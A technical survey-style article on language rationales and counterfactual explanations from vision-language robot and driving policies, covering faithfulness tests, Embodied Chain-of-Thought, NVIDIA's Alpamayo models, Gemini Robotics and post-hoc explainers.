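# Language rationales and counterfactual explanations from multimodal models in robot decision-making

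## What it means for a robot to explain a decision

A robot explains a decision when it gives a person an account of why it moved or stayed still. The account may be a sentence, such as "I stopped because a person is ahead", or a comparison with the same corridor without the person, in which the robot would have kept going. Such sentences became easy to produce once researchers began, around 2023, to build robot controllers from models trained on images and text from the web. They are harder to check, partly because a sentence can describe the corridor correctly but give the wrong reason for the robot's decision.

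### Policies and their outputs

A policy is the function that maps a robot's observations and instructions to its next action. It can be a handful of rules or a neural network with billions of parameters. Many recent policies start from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. For example, a VLM can take a photograph of a kitchen and answer a question about where the cup is. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) turned two VLMs into robot policies and called the result a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a policy that is built on a VLM and outputs robot motions or, in a car, a path to drive.

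RT-2 writes each arm command as a string of numbers. The command specifies a shift in three directions, a rotation about three axes, the gripper opening and whether to end the task. The range of each continuous quantity is divided into 256 equal bins, and the model is trained to write bin numbers where it would otherwise write words. The paper's example output, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", has seven numbers, although the format it describes requires eight. During a robot task, the software also blocks every token that is not a valid action, so the model could not add a remark even if its training favoured one.

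Later designs moved further from language. Early VLAs predicted actions inside the language model's own sequence of tokens, according to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026). More recent ones pass the VLM's internal features to a separate generator, which typically starts from random numbers and refines them into a motion. SmolVLA, one model of this type, outputs 50 future actions at a time with seven numbers in each, according to *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026). Decoding these 350 numbers would show what the arm is about to do, for example move left and close its gripper, but not why.

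Looking inside the network offers only limited help. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the internal mechanisms of VLAs as largely a black box. Researchers who study language models can relate internal activity to words the model might output next, but *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that a VLA outputs motions, which cannot be interpreted as directly.

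### Rationales and counterfactual explanations

A rationale is any statement in words of why the robot acts or acted as it did. If the policy writes it before producing the action, it is a reasoning trace, and the technique is usually called embodied chain-of-thought. If it is written after the action, often by a second model, it is a post-hoc explanation. The order matters because only text written before the action can influence it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) uses "post-hoc" more broadly, for any method added to an already trained model, and warns that such explanations may not reflect the true basis of a prediction.

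The other response is to vary the policy's input without examining how the policy works. A counterfactual explanation shows what change in the input would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the standard definition in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with banks rather than robots in mind. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year is refused a loan but would have received one with an income of £45,000. The applicant learns how the decision depended on a fact about the world, their income, without needing to know anything about the model's internals.

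Specialists call this an example-based technique, because what the person receives is a hypothetical example: one more input, together with the output it would have produced. Preintner, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are You Wrong?*, illustrate it with a robot that someone asks to fetch the cup with the wide handle. The description is correct and the robot picks the wrong cup. The explanation is a slightly reworded request for which the robot would have picked the right one. (Their experiments used models that choose between two 3D shapes; no robot took part.)

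In symbols, let x be the input and let a′ be some action other than the one the policy chose. The explanation is the x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to policy(x′) = a′

where d measures how far apart two inputs are. Wachter and colleagues solve a softened version. They minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model and y′ the output they want, and they raise the weight λ until f(x′) comes close enough to y′.

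The choice of d can change which explanation a robot gives. Suppose a mobile robot stops if the nearest person is less than two seconds away at its current speed. A person stands 1.5 metres ahead and the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, so it stops. The alternative a′ is to drive on. The robot would have done that if the person had been 2 metres away, a change of 0.5, or if its speed had been 0.75 metres per second, a change of 0.25. The speed change is numerically smaller, but the two changes are in different units. Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a sensible first choice, dividing each change by how much that quantity normally varies (its median absolute deviation) before adding the changes up. If distances in this corridor vary by about 1 metre and speeds by about 0.1 metres per second, the scaled changes are 0.5 for distance and 2.5 for speed, so the robot reports that it would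 have driven on had the person been 2 metres away. Both counterfactuals are true of the policy, and giving the person both is often more useful than giving only the nearest one. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals in many situations.

When the input is a camera image, the smallest change that flips a network's output can be a tiny adjustment to many pixels, invisible to a person. Security researchers call this an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues concede that it is essentially a counterfactual. They respond by requiring that x′ come from a possible world as well as lie close to x. Even a search over three variables can break that condition. In their test on law-school data, which coded race as 0 or 1, the unconstrained search returned students with a race of 0.3 or −0.4.

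Robot researchers therefore tend to make counterfactual edits to whole objects. A counterfactual edit is a controlled change to the robot's camera image, such as removing one object, to see whether the robot's action changes. Several systems turn these edited scenes into explanations. An edit that changes the action still reveals only one dependency. If a stopped robot drives on when a person is removed from the image, a half-closed door may also have contributed to the stop.

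### A robot stops in a corridor

Take a mobile robot that drives down a corridor, stops, and says "I stopped because a person is ahead". A listener can ask four questions:

1. Is there a person?
2. Did the robot stop?
3. Would it have driven on had the person been absent?
4. Would it have driven on had the sentence been different?

Anyone standing in the corridor can answer the first two questions. Whether there is a person is a question of grounding, the agreement between a rationale's description of the scene and the scene itself. If the corridor is empty, the mention of a person is a hallucination, a statement in a rationale about an object, event or cause that is not there.

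Checking whether the robot stopped tests reasoning-action consistency, the agreement between what a rationale says the robot will do and what it does. The answer is obvious when a robot is standing still, but less so when a driving model writes "slow down" and then outputs a path at constant speed. *VLADriveBench* (2026) scores such mismatches separately from hallucinations. Many driving systems make the comparison easier by putting a meta-action, a short verbal label for a manoeuvre such as "decelerate" or "keep lane", between the reasoning and the motion. The path itself is usually scored by average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted path and the path an expert took. ADE does not measure the rationale, so a car can follow the expert's path to within centimetres while its rationale describes a pedestrian who does not exist.

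The remaining two questions need an experiment. To test whether the person affected the decision, an experimenter can remove the person and keep everything else the same. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives a driving example in which a fallen tree blocks the lane, the rationale cites a clear adjacent lane and a dashed centre line, and the car changes lane. If the tree is removed from the image, the car should go straight on. To test whether the sentence affected the decision, the experimenter can leave the person in place, replace the text with "the corridor is clear", and let the policy produce its action from there.

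The two experiments, removing the person and overwriting the sentence, can give different answers. Two robots with the same camera can both stop for a person and produce the same sentence, yet use that sentence differently. In the first, the motor controller receives only the sentence. In the second, it receives the image features directly, and the sentence is a separate output, like a caption. If the person is removed, both robots drive on. If the sentence is overwritten while the person is still there (a test to run in simulation), only the first robot drives on. The person caused both robots to stop, but the sentence played no part in the second robot's stop. Removing the person can't reveal this difference because it changes the sentence along with the scene.

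The opposite failure is also possible. A robot might write "a person is ahead" in every corridor and stop because of that sentence, whether or not anyone is there.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) and *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) both ran this test by replacing the reasoning text of DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms. The latter found that the edits did not move the gripper in the intended direction. Foutter and colleagues set the strictest standard. They call a policy mechanistically faithful only if the observation affects the action solely through the reasoning trace. Overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must then produce a right turn, because the policy cannot recover the original manoeuvre from the image. They also show that a mechanistically faithful policy must pass every check of its text against the scene and the motion, but that passing these checks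 does not establish faithfulness, because a policy can pass them all and still compute the action by another path.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects what produced the action. Suppose a robot stops and then gives a post-hoc explanation that it stopped for a person. The explanation came after the stop, so it cannot have caused it, but it may still name the right cause. The test is to remove the person and check whether the robot still stops. People take a reasoning trace for the deliberation that led to the action, so a trace should also pass the overwriting test, which replaces the trace with different reasoning and checks whether the action changes.

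Plausibility is the degree to which a rationale convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. None of the four questions measures it. The rationale "I stopped because a person is ahead" will convince anyone who can see a person ahead, even if the robot stopped for a shadow on the floor.

The distinction between faithful and convincing explanations comes from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many authors confused the two, which they considered dangerous. For example, a judge may be in the worst position when a prediction that a defendant will reoffend comes with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning. They also argued that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. Showing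 that people work better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer.

One proposal is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and so will misdescribe it on some inputs. Six years after that proposal, there is still no direct measurement of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models. Overwriting a robot's sentence is a fairly demanding proxy of this kind.

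### Early systems

Systems for explaining robot decisions predate VLMs. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that summarised a robot's controller and answered co-workers' questions about it by filling in sentence templates. It worked with hand-written logic and with policies learned by trial and error. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, replaced templates with learned text. They paid annotators to watch 6,984 dashcam videos, about 77 hours of driving, and write down what the driver was doing and why, as a driving instructor might. They trained one network to control the car and another to write the explanations. In the "introspective" version, they tied the explanation network's visual attention to the controller's; in the version that produced "rationalizations",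 they did not. On 250 clips, human judges accepted 66.0% of the explanations from the best introspective version and 64.0% of the rationalizations, a difference of five clips. They accepted 93.5% and 92.8% of the descriptions of what the car was doing. These ratings measure whether an explanation seems right to an observer. The training explanations were also observers' judgments, as Kim and colleagues acknowledged, because annotators had to guess a human driver's reasons and nobody could supply the controller's own.

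## Rationales written before the action

Kim and colleagues used one network to drive and another to explain. A VLA can do both with a single network because the VLM inside it already generates text. How developers build and train the policy determines how much an explanation written before the action influences the motion.

### Text first, action second

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. To get a VLA to explain first and act second, developers put every training example in a fixed order: the camera image and instruction, then the text, then the action. The trained policy produces its output in the same order. Write o for the observation (including the instruction), z for the text and a for the action. The probability of a particular text and action together is

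policy(a, z | o) = policy(a | z, o) × policy(z | o)

Suppose the robot in the corridor writes "a person is ahead" with probability 0.9, and after writing it, stops with probability 0.95. The probability that it does both is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two quantities. It describes the order in which the text and action are written, but doesn't constrain how strongly the action depends on the text. Since the action term contains o as well as z, the network can compute the action from the image without using the text. The equation still holds even if the action is completely independent of the text, for example if the robot stops with probability 0.95 regardless of the text.

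Ordinary training does not rule this out. The usual objective is the sum of −log policy(z | o), which penalizes failing to reproduce the training text, and −log policy(a | z, o), which penalizes failing to reproduce the recorded action. Using the text to predict the action reduces the loss only where it improves on the prediction from the image alone.

A designer could prevent the action step from bypassing the text by hiding the image from it, leaving policy(a | z). This would meet Foutter and colleagues' strict standard of faithfulness. But the text would then have to include all the information required for the motion, such as the position of a cup handle to within a few millimetres. Few sentences are that detailed, and the robot and driving systems described below all keep the image available to the action step.

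### Embodied Chain-of-Thought

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for robot arms to write out its reasoning before acting. They started from the design of OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter policy that maps an image and an instruction directly to seven action tokens. They argue that asking such a policy to think step by step does little good, because its language model is small and its robot training examples are simple. Their training examples therefore include written reasoning, always with the same six fields in the same order.

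| Field | What the policy writes | Where the training label came from |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The instruction, rephrased | Gemini 1.0, a language model |
| Plan | The steps needed to finish the task | Gemini 1.0, given the instruction, a scene description and the recorded movements |
| Subtask | The current step, with a short reason | Gemini 1.0, from the same material |
| Move | A direction such as "move left", with a short reason | Direction: the arm's recorded motion over the next four time steps. Reason: Gemini 1.0 |
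| Gripper | The gripper's pixel position in the image | Two image models, combined with the arm's recorded position |
| Objects | The name and bounding box of each object | A VLM that describes the scene and a detector that locates what it mentions |

In one trace, the task is to put a carrot in a red bowl. The plan is to move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl, and release it. The subtask field records that the robot has already grasped the carrot and must now go to the bowl. The move field gives "move right" because the bowl is to the right. The gripper and object fields give the pixel locations of the gripper and the named objects, so a person can draw the boxes on the camera image and check which object the policy has called a carrot.

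The labelling software generated all the training traces. It took seven days to process 2.5 million time steps from Bridge V2, a collection of 60,000 demonstrations in which people operated a robot arm remotely. The software kept an object if the detector's confidence was above 0.3 for the box and 0.2 for the match with the text. These thresholds are fairly permissive, so some of the traces probably name or locate objects wrongly.

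Zawalski and colleagues then ran 314 trials per policy on a real arm, many of them with unfamiliar objects or instructions. With the camera in a familiar position, the policy with traces succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 44% for OpenVLA, which was trained on the same demonstrations without traces. With the camera moved, the figures were 64% and 30%. A version with traces that covered only subtasks, not positions or movements, reached 48% in both settings, so the fields about the physical scene account for much of the gain. The policy with traces did especially well when the task required inferring which object the instruction meant. On "put the edible object in the bowl", it succeeded in 88% of trials with the familiar camera, compared with 25% for OpenVLA. It did worse than OpenVLA at putting a mushroom in a tall cup, succeeding in 30% of trials compared with 80%.

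Higher success rates show that training on traces helps. They are weaker evidence that the arm follows the text, since learning to write down object positions could also improve the internal features the network uses to compute actions. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the policy could write one plan and carry out another, though they report that traces and actions often correlate strongly. In one failure, the instruction was to pick up a screwdriver, but the arm reached for a hammer. The trace had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver, so a person reading it would at least know where to start looking for the fault.

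The correction test gives better evidence. On three of the hardest tasks, including the mushroom and the tall cup, the policy succeeded in only 32% of trials without corrections. The test then let an operator interrupt each trial once and say what was wrong, for example that the screwdriver was in the back right corner. ChatGPT rewrote the trace to fit the remark, and the policy continued from the rewritten trace, which stayed fixed for five steps. Success rose to 80%. OpenVLA and the 55-billion-parameter RT-2-X gained less when they received the same kind of correction through their instructions.

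This comes close to the overwriting test, because somebody else changed the text and the arm behaved differently. But the operator correctly placed the screwdriver in the back right corner, so the new text agreed with the image, and the test cannot show which of them the arm would have followed in a conflict. It also shows what a corrected trace can do, which is not quite the same as what the policy's own trace does on an ordinary run. The result does not necessarily hold for other policies, as the failed edits to DeepThinkVLA's text show.

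Traces also slow the robot down. OpenVLA generates 7 tokens per time step, and the version with traces generates 350. For their main results, Zawalski and colleagues kept the higher-level parts of the trace fixed for five steps at a time, which made the policy 24% faster without lowering success in a small comparison of 25 trials. Running two copies of the policy in parallel, one to update the plan and one to act, made it 40% faster but used twice the compute. With either method, a person may be reading a plan that the policy generated for a slightly earlier scene.

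### NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models

Driving leaves less time to generate text, and the reasons for a manoeuvre often involve other people's movements. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) generates a reasoning trace before the path. The paper first criticises existing driving datasets for containing vague advice to "be cautious", reasons irrelevant to the manoeuvre, such as sunny weather, and reasons based on later events. Labellers had watched the whole video, so they could cite an event that happened after the driver had already reacted.

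NVIDIA's answer was the Chain of Causation dataset, with 700,000 labelled video segments. The labelling goes as follows:

1. Software selects clips in which the car makes a clear decision, such as slowing for the vehicle in front.
2. It marks a keyframe, usually about half a second before the car starts to react.
3. A labeller lists what could have influenced the decision, using only the two seconds before the keyframe.
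4. The labeller looks at the following six seconds and chooses the decision from a closed list, with at most one entry for speed and one for steering. "Yield" and "lane change" are two of the entries.
5. The labeller writes a short trace that links the decision to the listed causes and leaves out everything else.

People labelled some of the clips. A second annotator checked each of these, and auditors rechecked 10% to 20%. NVIDIA used large VLMs such as GPT-5 to label the rest, giving them the video at two frames per second and the car's recorded path, speed and meta-actions. For these clips, software set the keyframe wherever the meta-action changed.

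To check the labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. NVIDIA reports that traces made this way scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 also writes labels of this kind, so its grades would be hard to trust without a human comparison. NVIDIA compared the automatic grades with human grades and found that they agreed 92% of the time.

The model itself has two parts. A language backbone called Cosmos-Reason takes in images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion, and writes the trace. A smaller network, the action expert, then generates the path with a method closely related to the diffusion models that make images. In training, the expert receives a mixture of the recorded driving commands a and random noise ε,

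aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

with t between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction a − ε, which leads from the noise to the commands. On the road it starts from pure noise and takes five or ten small steps in the predicted direction.

The expert outputs 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second, and a simple model of vehicle motion turns them into positions. If a car is going straight at 10 metres per second and the expert outputs an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared, a tenth of a second later the car is moving at 9.8 metres per second and has covered 0.99 metres. If it kept braking at that rate, it would stop after 5 seconds and 25 metres.

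The action expert uses the backbone's stored features for the images, the car's motion and the trace. This is policy(a | z, o) with the observation still available, so here too the expert can choose a path without relying on the text. During training, the backbone also learns to generate the path itself, as 128 tokens that follow the trace. NVIDIA doesn't use that output on the road because generating it takes 222 milliseconds, compared with about 9 for the expert.

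One published example shows an all-way stop. In the model's trace, the car is "stopping at the intersection due to the stop sign and oncoming traffic". The trace lists a black SUV and a white pickup truck as the vehicles to yield to and ends with "After stopping, ego accelerates and continues straight, maintaining lane position." ("Ego" is the car the model controls.) In the accompanying path, the car yields to the vehicles that entered the intersection first. The clip's reference label also includes a black SUV and a white vehicle crossing, so the trace, scene and path agree in this example.

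The rationale and the path do not always match. In another example, at a stop sign, a version of the model from an earlier stage of training wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA later added a reward for matching the two.

Writing the trace improved the driving. NVIDIA scored the path with a lenient form of ADE, in which the model proposes six paths and only the one closest to the expert's counts. On difficult clips, the error over six seconds was 0.994 metres for a version that output only a path, 0.928 for one that first wrote meta-actions (short verbal labels), and 0.868 for one that first wrote a full trace. About half of the improvement came with the meta-actions alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11%, down from 17% without the trace. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%,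 a difference well within the reported margins of error.

According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, the generations before Alpamayo 2 Super, including Alpamayo 1.5, had 10 billion parameters and focused on the view ahead. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA announced in 2026, combines a 32-billion-parameter language backbone with a 2-billion-parameter diffusion decoder and takes input from up to seven cameras covering all directions. Besides the trace and the path, it can output meta-actions, answer questions about the scene, draw boxes around the objects it mentions, and write Chain of Causation labels for new clips.

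The measured gains are modest. NVIDIA's developer guide to the model compares it with Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. On 1,434 difficult clips, the path error fell by half a centimetre, from 0.916 to 0.911 metres. The score on NVIDIA's own test of driving reasoning rose from 0.414 to 0.433, while GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502. In closed-loop simulation, where the model's own driving changes what it encounters next, the score rose from 1.37 to 1.50, each plus or minus about 0.1. The clearest improvement was on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, where the score rose from 74.2 to 79.2.

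NVIDIA says that having both the trace and the path helps developers diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation, and sometimes it will. If the trace omits a cyclist and the car drives at the cyclist, perception is a sensible place to look. But the decoder generates the path from the backbone's internal representation, which may include the cyclist even if the text does not.

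A rationale may also come from a different model than the one controlling the vehicle. NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super as an offline teacher for smaller models that run inside the vehicle. The teacher's trace then explains what the teacher would have done, but the smaller model may have braked for a different reason.

### The "thinking" of Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind calls its models' reasoning traces "thinking". *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a system in which two models write text. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, is a VLM that takes the user's request and issues one instruction at a time. The VLA, also named Gemini Robotics 1.5, carries out each instruction. When thinking is switched on, the VLA first writes a trace and then uses it as an additional input when generating the action.

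If the planner is asked to pack a suitcase for London, it might check the weather forecast and send the VLA the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA splits this into movements that each last a few seconds, and may split those into smaller motions, such as closing the gripper.

In one recorded run, the humanoid robot Apollo puts objects into a white bag. Each trace gives the next step and then describes the motion, including which wrist turns and in which direction. When a water bottle slips from the right hand and lands near the left one, the next trace changes the step to picking up the bottle with the left hand, and the robot recovers from the slip.

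Parada (2025) wrote in the model's announcement, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, that the model "shows its process" and that its explanations make its decisions more transparent. According to the technical report, people can inspect the robot's planned actions and predict its next steps, which the team expects to improve trust and safety. The team describes its evidence for this as qualitative, and the bottle example is typical. It is persuasive evidence that the text described the robot's plan, because both the text and the robot's behaviour changed when the bottle slipped. But it doesn't show that the robot used its left hand because of the text. The slipped bottle was visible to the camera, so a policy that took its action directly from the image could have done the same.

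The evidence that text influences the robot's actions is stronger for the planner's instructions than for the VLA's own thinking. The VLA receives its part of the plan in words, so a wrong instruction sends the robot after the wrong goal. Planning errors accounted for failures in 25.5% of cases with the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the planner, and in 9% with the specialised planner. On long tasks, the VLA with thinking but no planner completed at most 44% of the work, while the two models together often completed close to 80%. A user who wants to know why the robot went to the wardrobe will therefore usually learn more from the planner's text than from the VLA's.

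Later releases include less information about the VLA's own text. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says that the July 2026 model lets robots "reason through every movement", but it assigns planning steps and talking with people to the separate planner and describes no readable trace from the VLA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* lists action as the only output of the version that runs on the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces the November 2026 model as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. It is unclear whether users can read this model's thinking, as they could with version 1.5.

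### Reasons written in hindsight

The recordings in these newer datasets do not include reasons, so the models that label them have to supply some, as the annotators of Kim and colleagues' dashcam videos did. For Embodied Chain-of-Thought, Gemini 1.0 received the arm's recorded movement, and for Alpamayo-R1, the labelling model received the path that the car was about to take. Both models then produced a reason that fitted the action.

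Suppose a driver slows down because a passenger wants to get out, and a pedestrian happens to be standing near the kerb. A labeller who sees the slowing car and the pedestrian on video writes that the car slows for the pedestrian, and any reviewer would accept this. A policy trained on many such labels learns which reasons people find fitting for which manoeuvres. In that sense it learns to rationalise, even though it writes its explanation before it acts.

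NVIDIA's procedure removes some of these errors. Labellers may not cite anything that happened after the keyframe, and if no listed cause explains a decision, they mark the cause as unobserved. They also prefer the immediate cause, so if a car is third in the queue at a red light, they record that it stopped for the car in front. These rules exclude reasons that could not have been the driver's, but they can't show which of several possible reasons was, because that would require repeating the drive without the pedestrian. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that automatic labels may contain faulty causal links and that a model can learn quirks of the labelling as well as how to drive.

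Writing labels in hindsight may also help by making the policy more likely to use the text. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on either side. The labeller knew which way the driver went, so the label includes that choice, which can't be determined from the image. During training, the policy can then predict the recorded action better by using the text. The "move" field in Embodied Chain-of-Thought works the same way, since software computed it from the motion that followed.

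This benefit applies to the part of the trace that names the action. In "nudge left because of the parked van", the words "nudge left" give the policy information about the path that the image may not contain, while the rest mostly repeats what is already in the image. A policy trained this way could follow the stated action closely and make no use of the stated reason, which is the part a person would take as the explanation. An experimenter who overwrites a trace should therefore change the action and the reason separately.

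Alpamayo 2 Super's labelling can become circular. By default, the model labels clips using the car's recorded future path. For clips without one, NVIDIA provides code that has the model predict a path, feeds the prediction back as though it were observed motion, and has the model write a reason for it. Nobody drove that path, so there is no driver's reason to compare with the label. On 8,000 clips with a recorded future, the model's labels were compared with annotations by experts, who were also interpreting other people's driving. NVIDIA's internal judge model scored the similarity at 0.652, compared with 0.450 for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model of similar size.

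### Reasoning without readable text

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to go from images to a path, just inside the 100 that NVIDIA gives as the usual limit for driving. Writing a 40-token reasoning trace takes 70 of those milliseconds, and without it the whole process takes 29. At the same speed, a 350-token trace, as Zawalski and colleagues used, would take about 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 15 metres per second travels 9 metres. Developers who want the benefits of reasoning with less delay have to cut some of the text.

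The mildest way to cut the written reasoning is to produce it less often. *ThinkingVLA* (2026), a design for robot arms that alternates reasoning in words and in images, describes the delay as inherent to all models that reason before acting. Its policy can skip parts of the chain, and the paper proposes going further by reasoning only at complex or uncertain steps. The text that remains is still in ordinary language. But the robot gives no reason for the steps it treats as routine, so if it mistakes a dangerous step for a routine one, an investigator has no explanation for the step that most needs one.

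Continuous reasoning replaces the words in a rationale with vectors. When a language model writes a token, it reduces a long vector of internal numbers to one entry from its vocabulary. A model that reasons continuously skips this reduction and feeds the vector itself into the next step. A vector can hold much more information than a word, so a few vectors may replace a long written trace, but people can't read them directly.

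Fast-ThinkAct, a 2026 design for robots, tries to keep some of the readability. It compresses the reasoning into a small number of vectors, and a separate language model learns to turn those vectors back into sentences. With h for the vectors, the factorisation becomes

policy(a, h | o) = policy(a | h, o) × policy(h | o)

and the sentence, if anyone asks for it, comes from a further step that takes h as its input. The robot can move without ever producing it.

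That sentence resembles a post-hoc explanation by a second model, although this second model has more information than an observer would because it has access to the policy's internal reasoning. The sentence may still omit or misrepresent part of what the vectors contain. Overwriting it would have no effect on the robot, because the motion does not depend on it. To test whether the reasoning affects the motion, an experimenter would have to alter the vectors, and would first need to know which change to them corresponds to "the corridor is clear".

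## Rationales written after the action

Even if a robot's policy outputs only numbers, a second model can explain what the robot did by studying a record of the run. This doesn't slow the robot down, because the explanation can wait until someone asks for it. The difficulty is that the second model did not make the decision, so the link between its words and the decision depends mostly on what the record contains. For the robot that stopped in the corridor, the record might be any of these:

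| What the second model receives | Example from the corridor | How the explanation can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw states and actions | Position, speed and distance readings, with the command that followed each | The model has to guess the rule behind the commands |
| A summary of sensor data | "10:02, person ahead. 10:03, robot stops." | The summary may omit or misreport the cause |
| Logs of the robot's software modules | "Navigation: path blocked, waiting" | Irrelevant entries may mislead the model, and the cause may never have reached the log |
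| A simplified copy of the policy | "If a person is within 2 metres, stop" | The copy may stop for a different reason than the policy did |

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, used a simplified copy. Theirs is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. One branch might test whether a room contains rubble and, if it does, end in "remove the rubble". The method has three steps:

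1. Software trains the tree to imitate the policy. It lets the tree act, adds the states the tree reaches to the training data, and trains again, because a slightly wrong copy soon gets into situations that the original never met.
2. To explain an action, the software follows the tree from the top down to that action and keeps the tests along the way.
3. Templates turn those tests into text. A language model receives the text with a description of the environment and some worked examples, and writes the explanation.

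With T for the tree and s for a state, the first step solves

minimise the average of loss(T(s), policy(s)) over the states s

The loss is small if the tree chooses the same actions as the policy, even if it does so for different reasons. Suppose a light in the corridor comes on whenever a person enters. A policy that stops for people and a tree that stops for the light would choose the same actions in every run, and the language model's explanation would be that the robot stopped because of the light.

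The main test used a simulated search-and-rescue task on a grid, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written rules, so Zhang and colleagues knew the right explanation for every move. The engineer clears rubble as soon as possible under the "rescue" rules, but explores every room first under the "search" rules. Some moves fit both sets of rules. An engineer going east could be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room, and only its next move will show which.

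When GPT-4 was asked to explain the search agent's moves in these ambiguous states, it named the strategy correctly in 90% of cases if it was given the tree path. It never did so when given a sequence of states and actions, or no record of the agent's behaviour. Each figure comes from 20 explanations scored by one expert, so the gap is 18 correct against none, which is too large to put down to chance. GPT-4 had assumed that an agent in a rescue task was trying to rescue. This was true of the rescue agent, for which GPT-4 scored 60% and 70% without the tree path. For the search agent, the tree path contained tests for unexplored rooms and none for rubble, which was enough to correct the assumption. The raw states and actions were also evidence of the agent's strategy, but GPT-4 didn't make enough use of them.

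The tree path was less useful for identifying the search agent's current goal. It led to the right goal in only 35% of the ambiguous cases (the alternatives again scored zero). It also gives little information about what the agent will do once the current action completes a goal. When the rescue agent was one step from its goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted the following action 40% of the time from the tree-based explanation and 75% of the time from the one based on states and actions.

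Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank explanations by four language models in three environments. GPT-4o usually ranked explanations based on the tree path first. But among GPT-4's explanations of a Pacman agent, it ranked the one written without any record most correct in 40% of samples and the tree-based one in 32%. Tree-based explanations contained far fewer hallucinations than the others. Those based on states and actions sometimes contained more than those written without any record, apparently because GPT-4 wrote more cautiously when it had no record to interpret.

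A tree could probably copy these agents easily because they followed hand-written rules. The tree also needs structured inputs, such as a list of the rooms the agent has explored, and can't work from camera images. A robot with a camera would need another model to produce the list, and that model's mistakes would carry over into the tree. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to work better for explanations like "the robot went to the kitchen" than for explanations of individual motor commands. They accept that nothing guarantees the explanations match the policy's actual reasoning, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, a claim they tested with 29 participants. That standard is more reasonable for someone who wants to know which room the robot will enter next than for an accident investigator.

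A language model can also get the environment wrong. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, tested this in seven small environments, including a slippery grid and the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle. They asked language models questions that an explanation depends on, such as which action is best or whether a state is a dead end. They checked the answers with a model checker, a program that calculates exactly how likely each action is to lead to the goal. Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model, passed 43%. Random guessing passed 51%. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle but only 59%, close to guessing, on a job-scheduling task. A model that fails such questions can't reliably explain any policy in that environment. But a perfect score would not have prevented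 GPT-4's error about the search agent, because the questions concern the best possible behaviour and that agent was following different rules.

### Explaining failures

People often want an explanation because something has gone wrong. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) turns a failed robot run into text and prompts GPT-4 to explain what happened. It uses camera, depth and sound recordings and the gripper's state. The system first identifies the objects present, their states and their arrangement, for example that an apple is inside a white bowl. It then writes captions for the moments when the arrangement changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a step of its plan.

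GPT-4 checks the plan one step at a time. If a step did not achieve its aim, GPT-4 receives the captions up to that point and explains the failure. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, GPT-4 looks for a mistake in the plan. In one run, the robot tried to put a pot on a burner at 00:44 with nothing in its gripper. GPT-4 traced the failure to 00:36, when the robot dropped the pot on the way.

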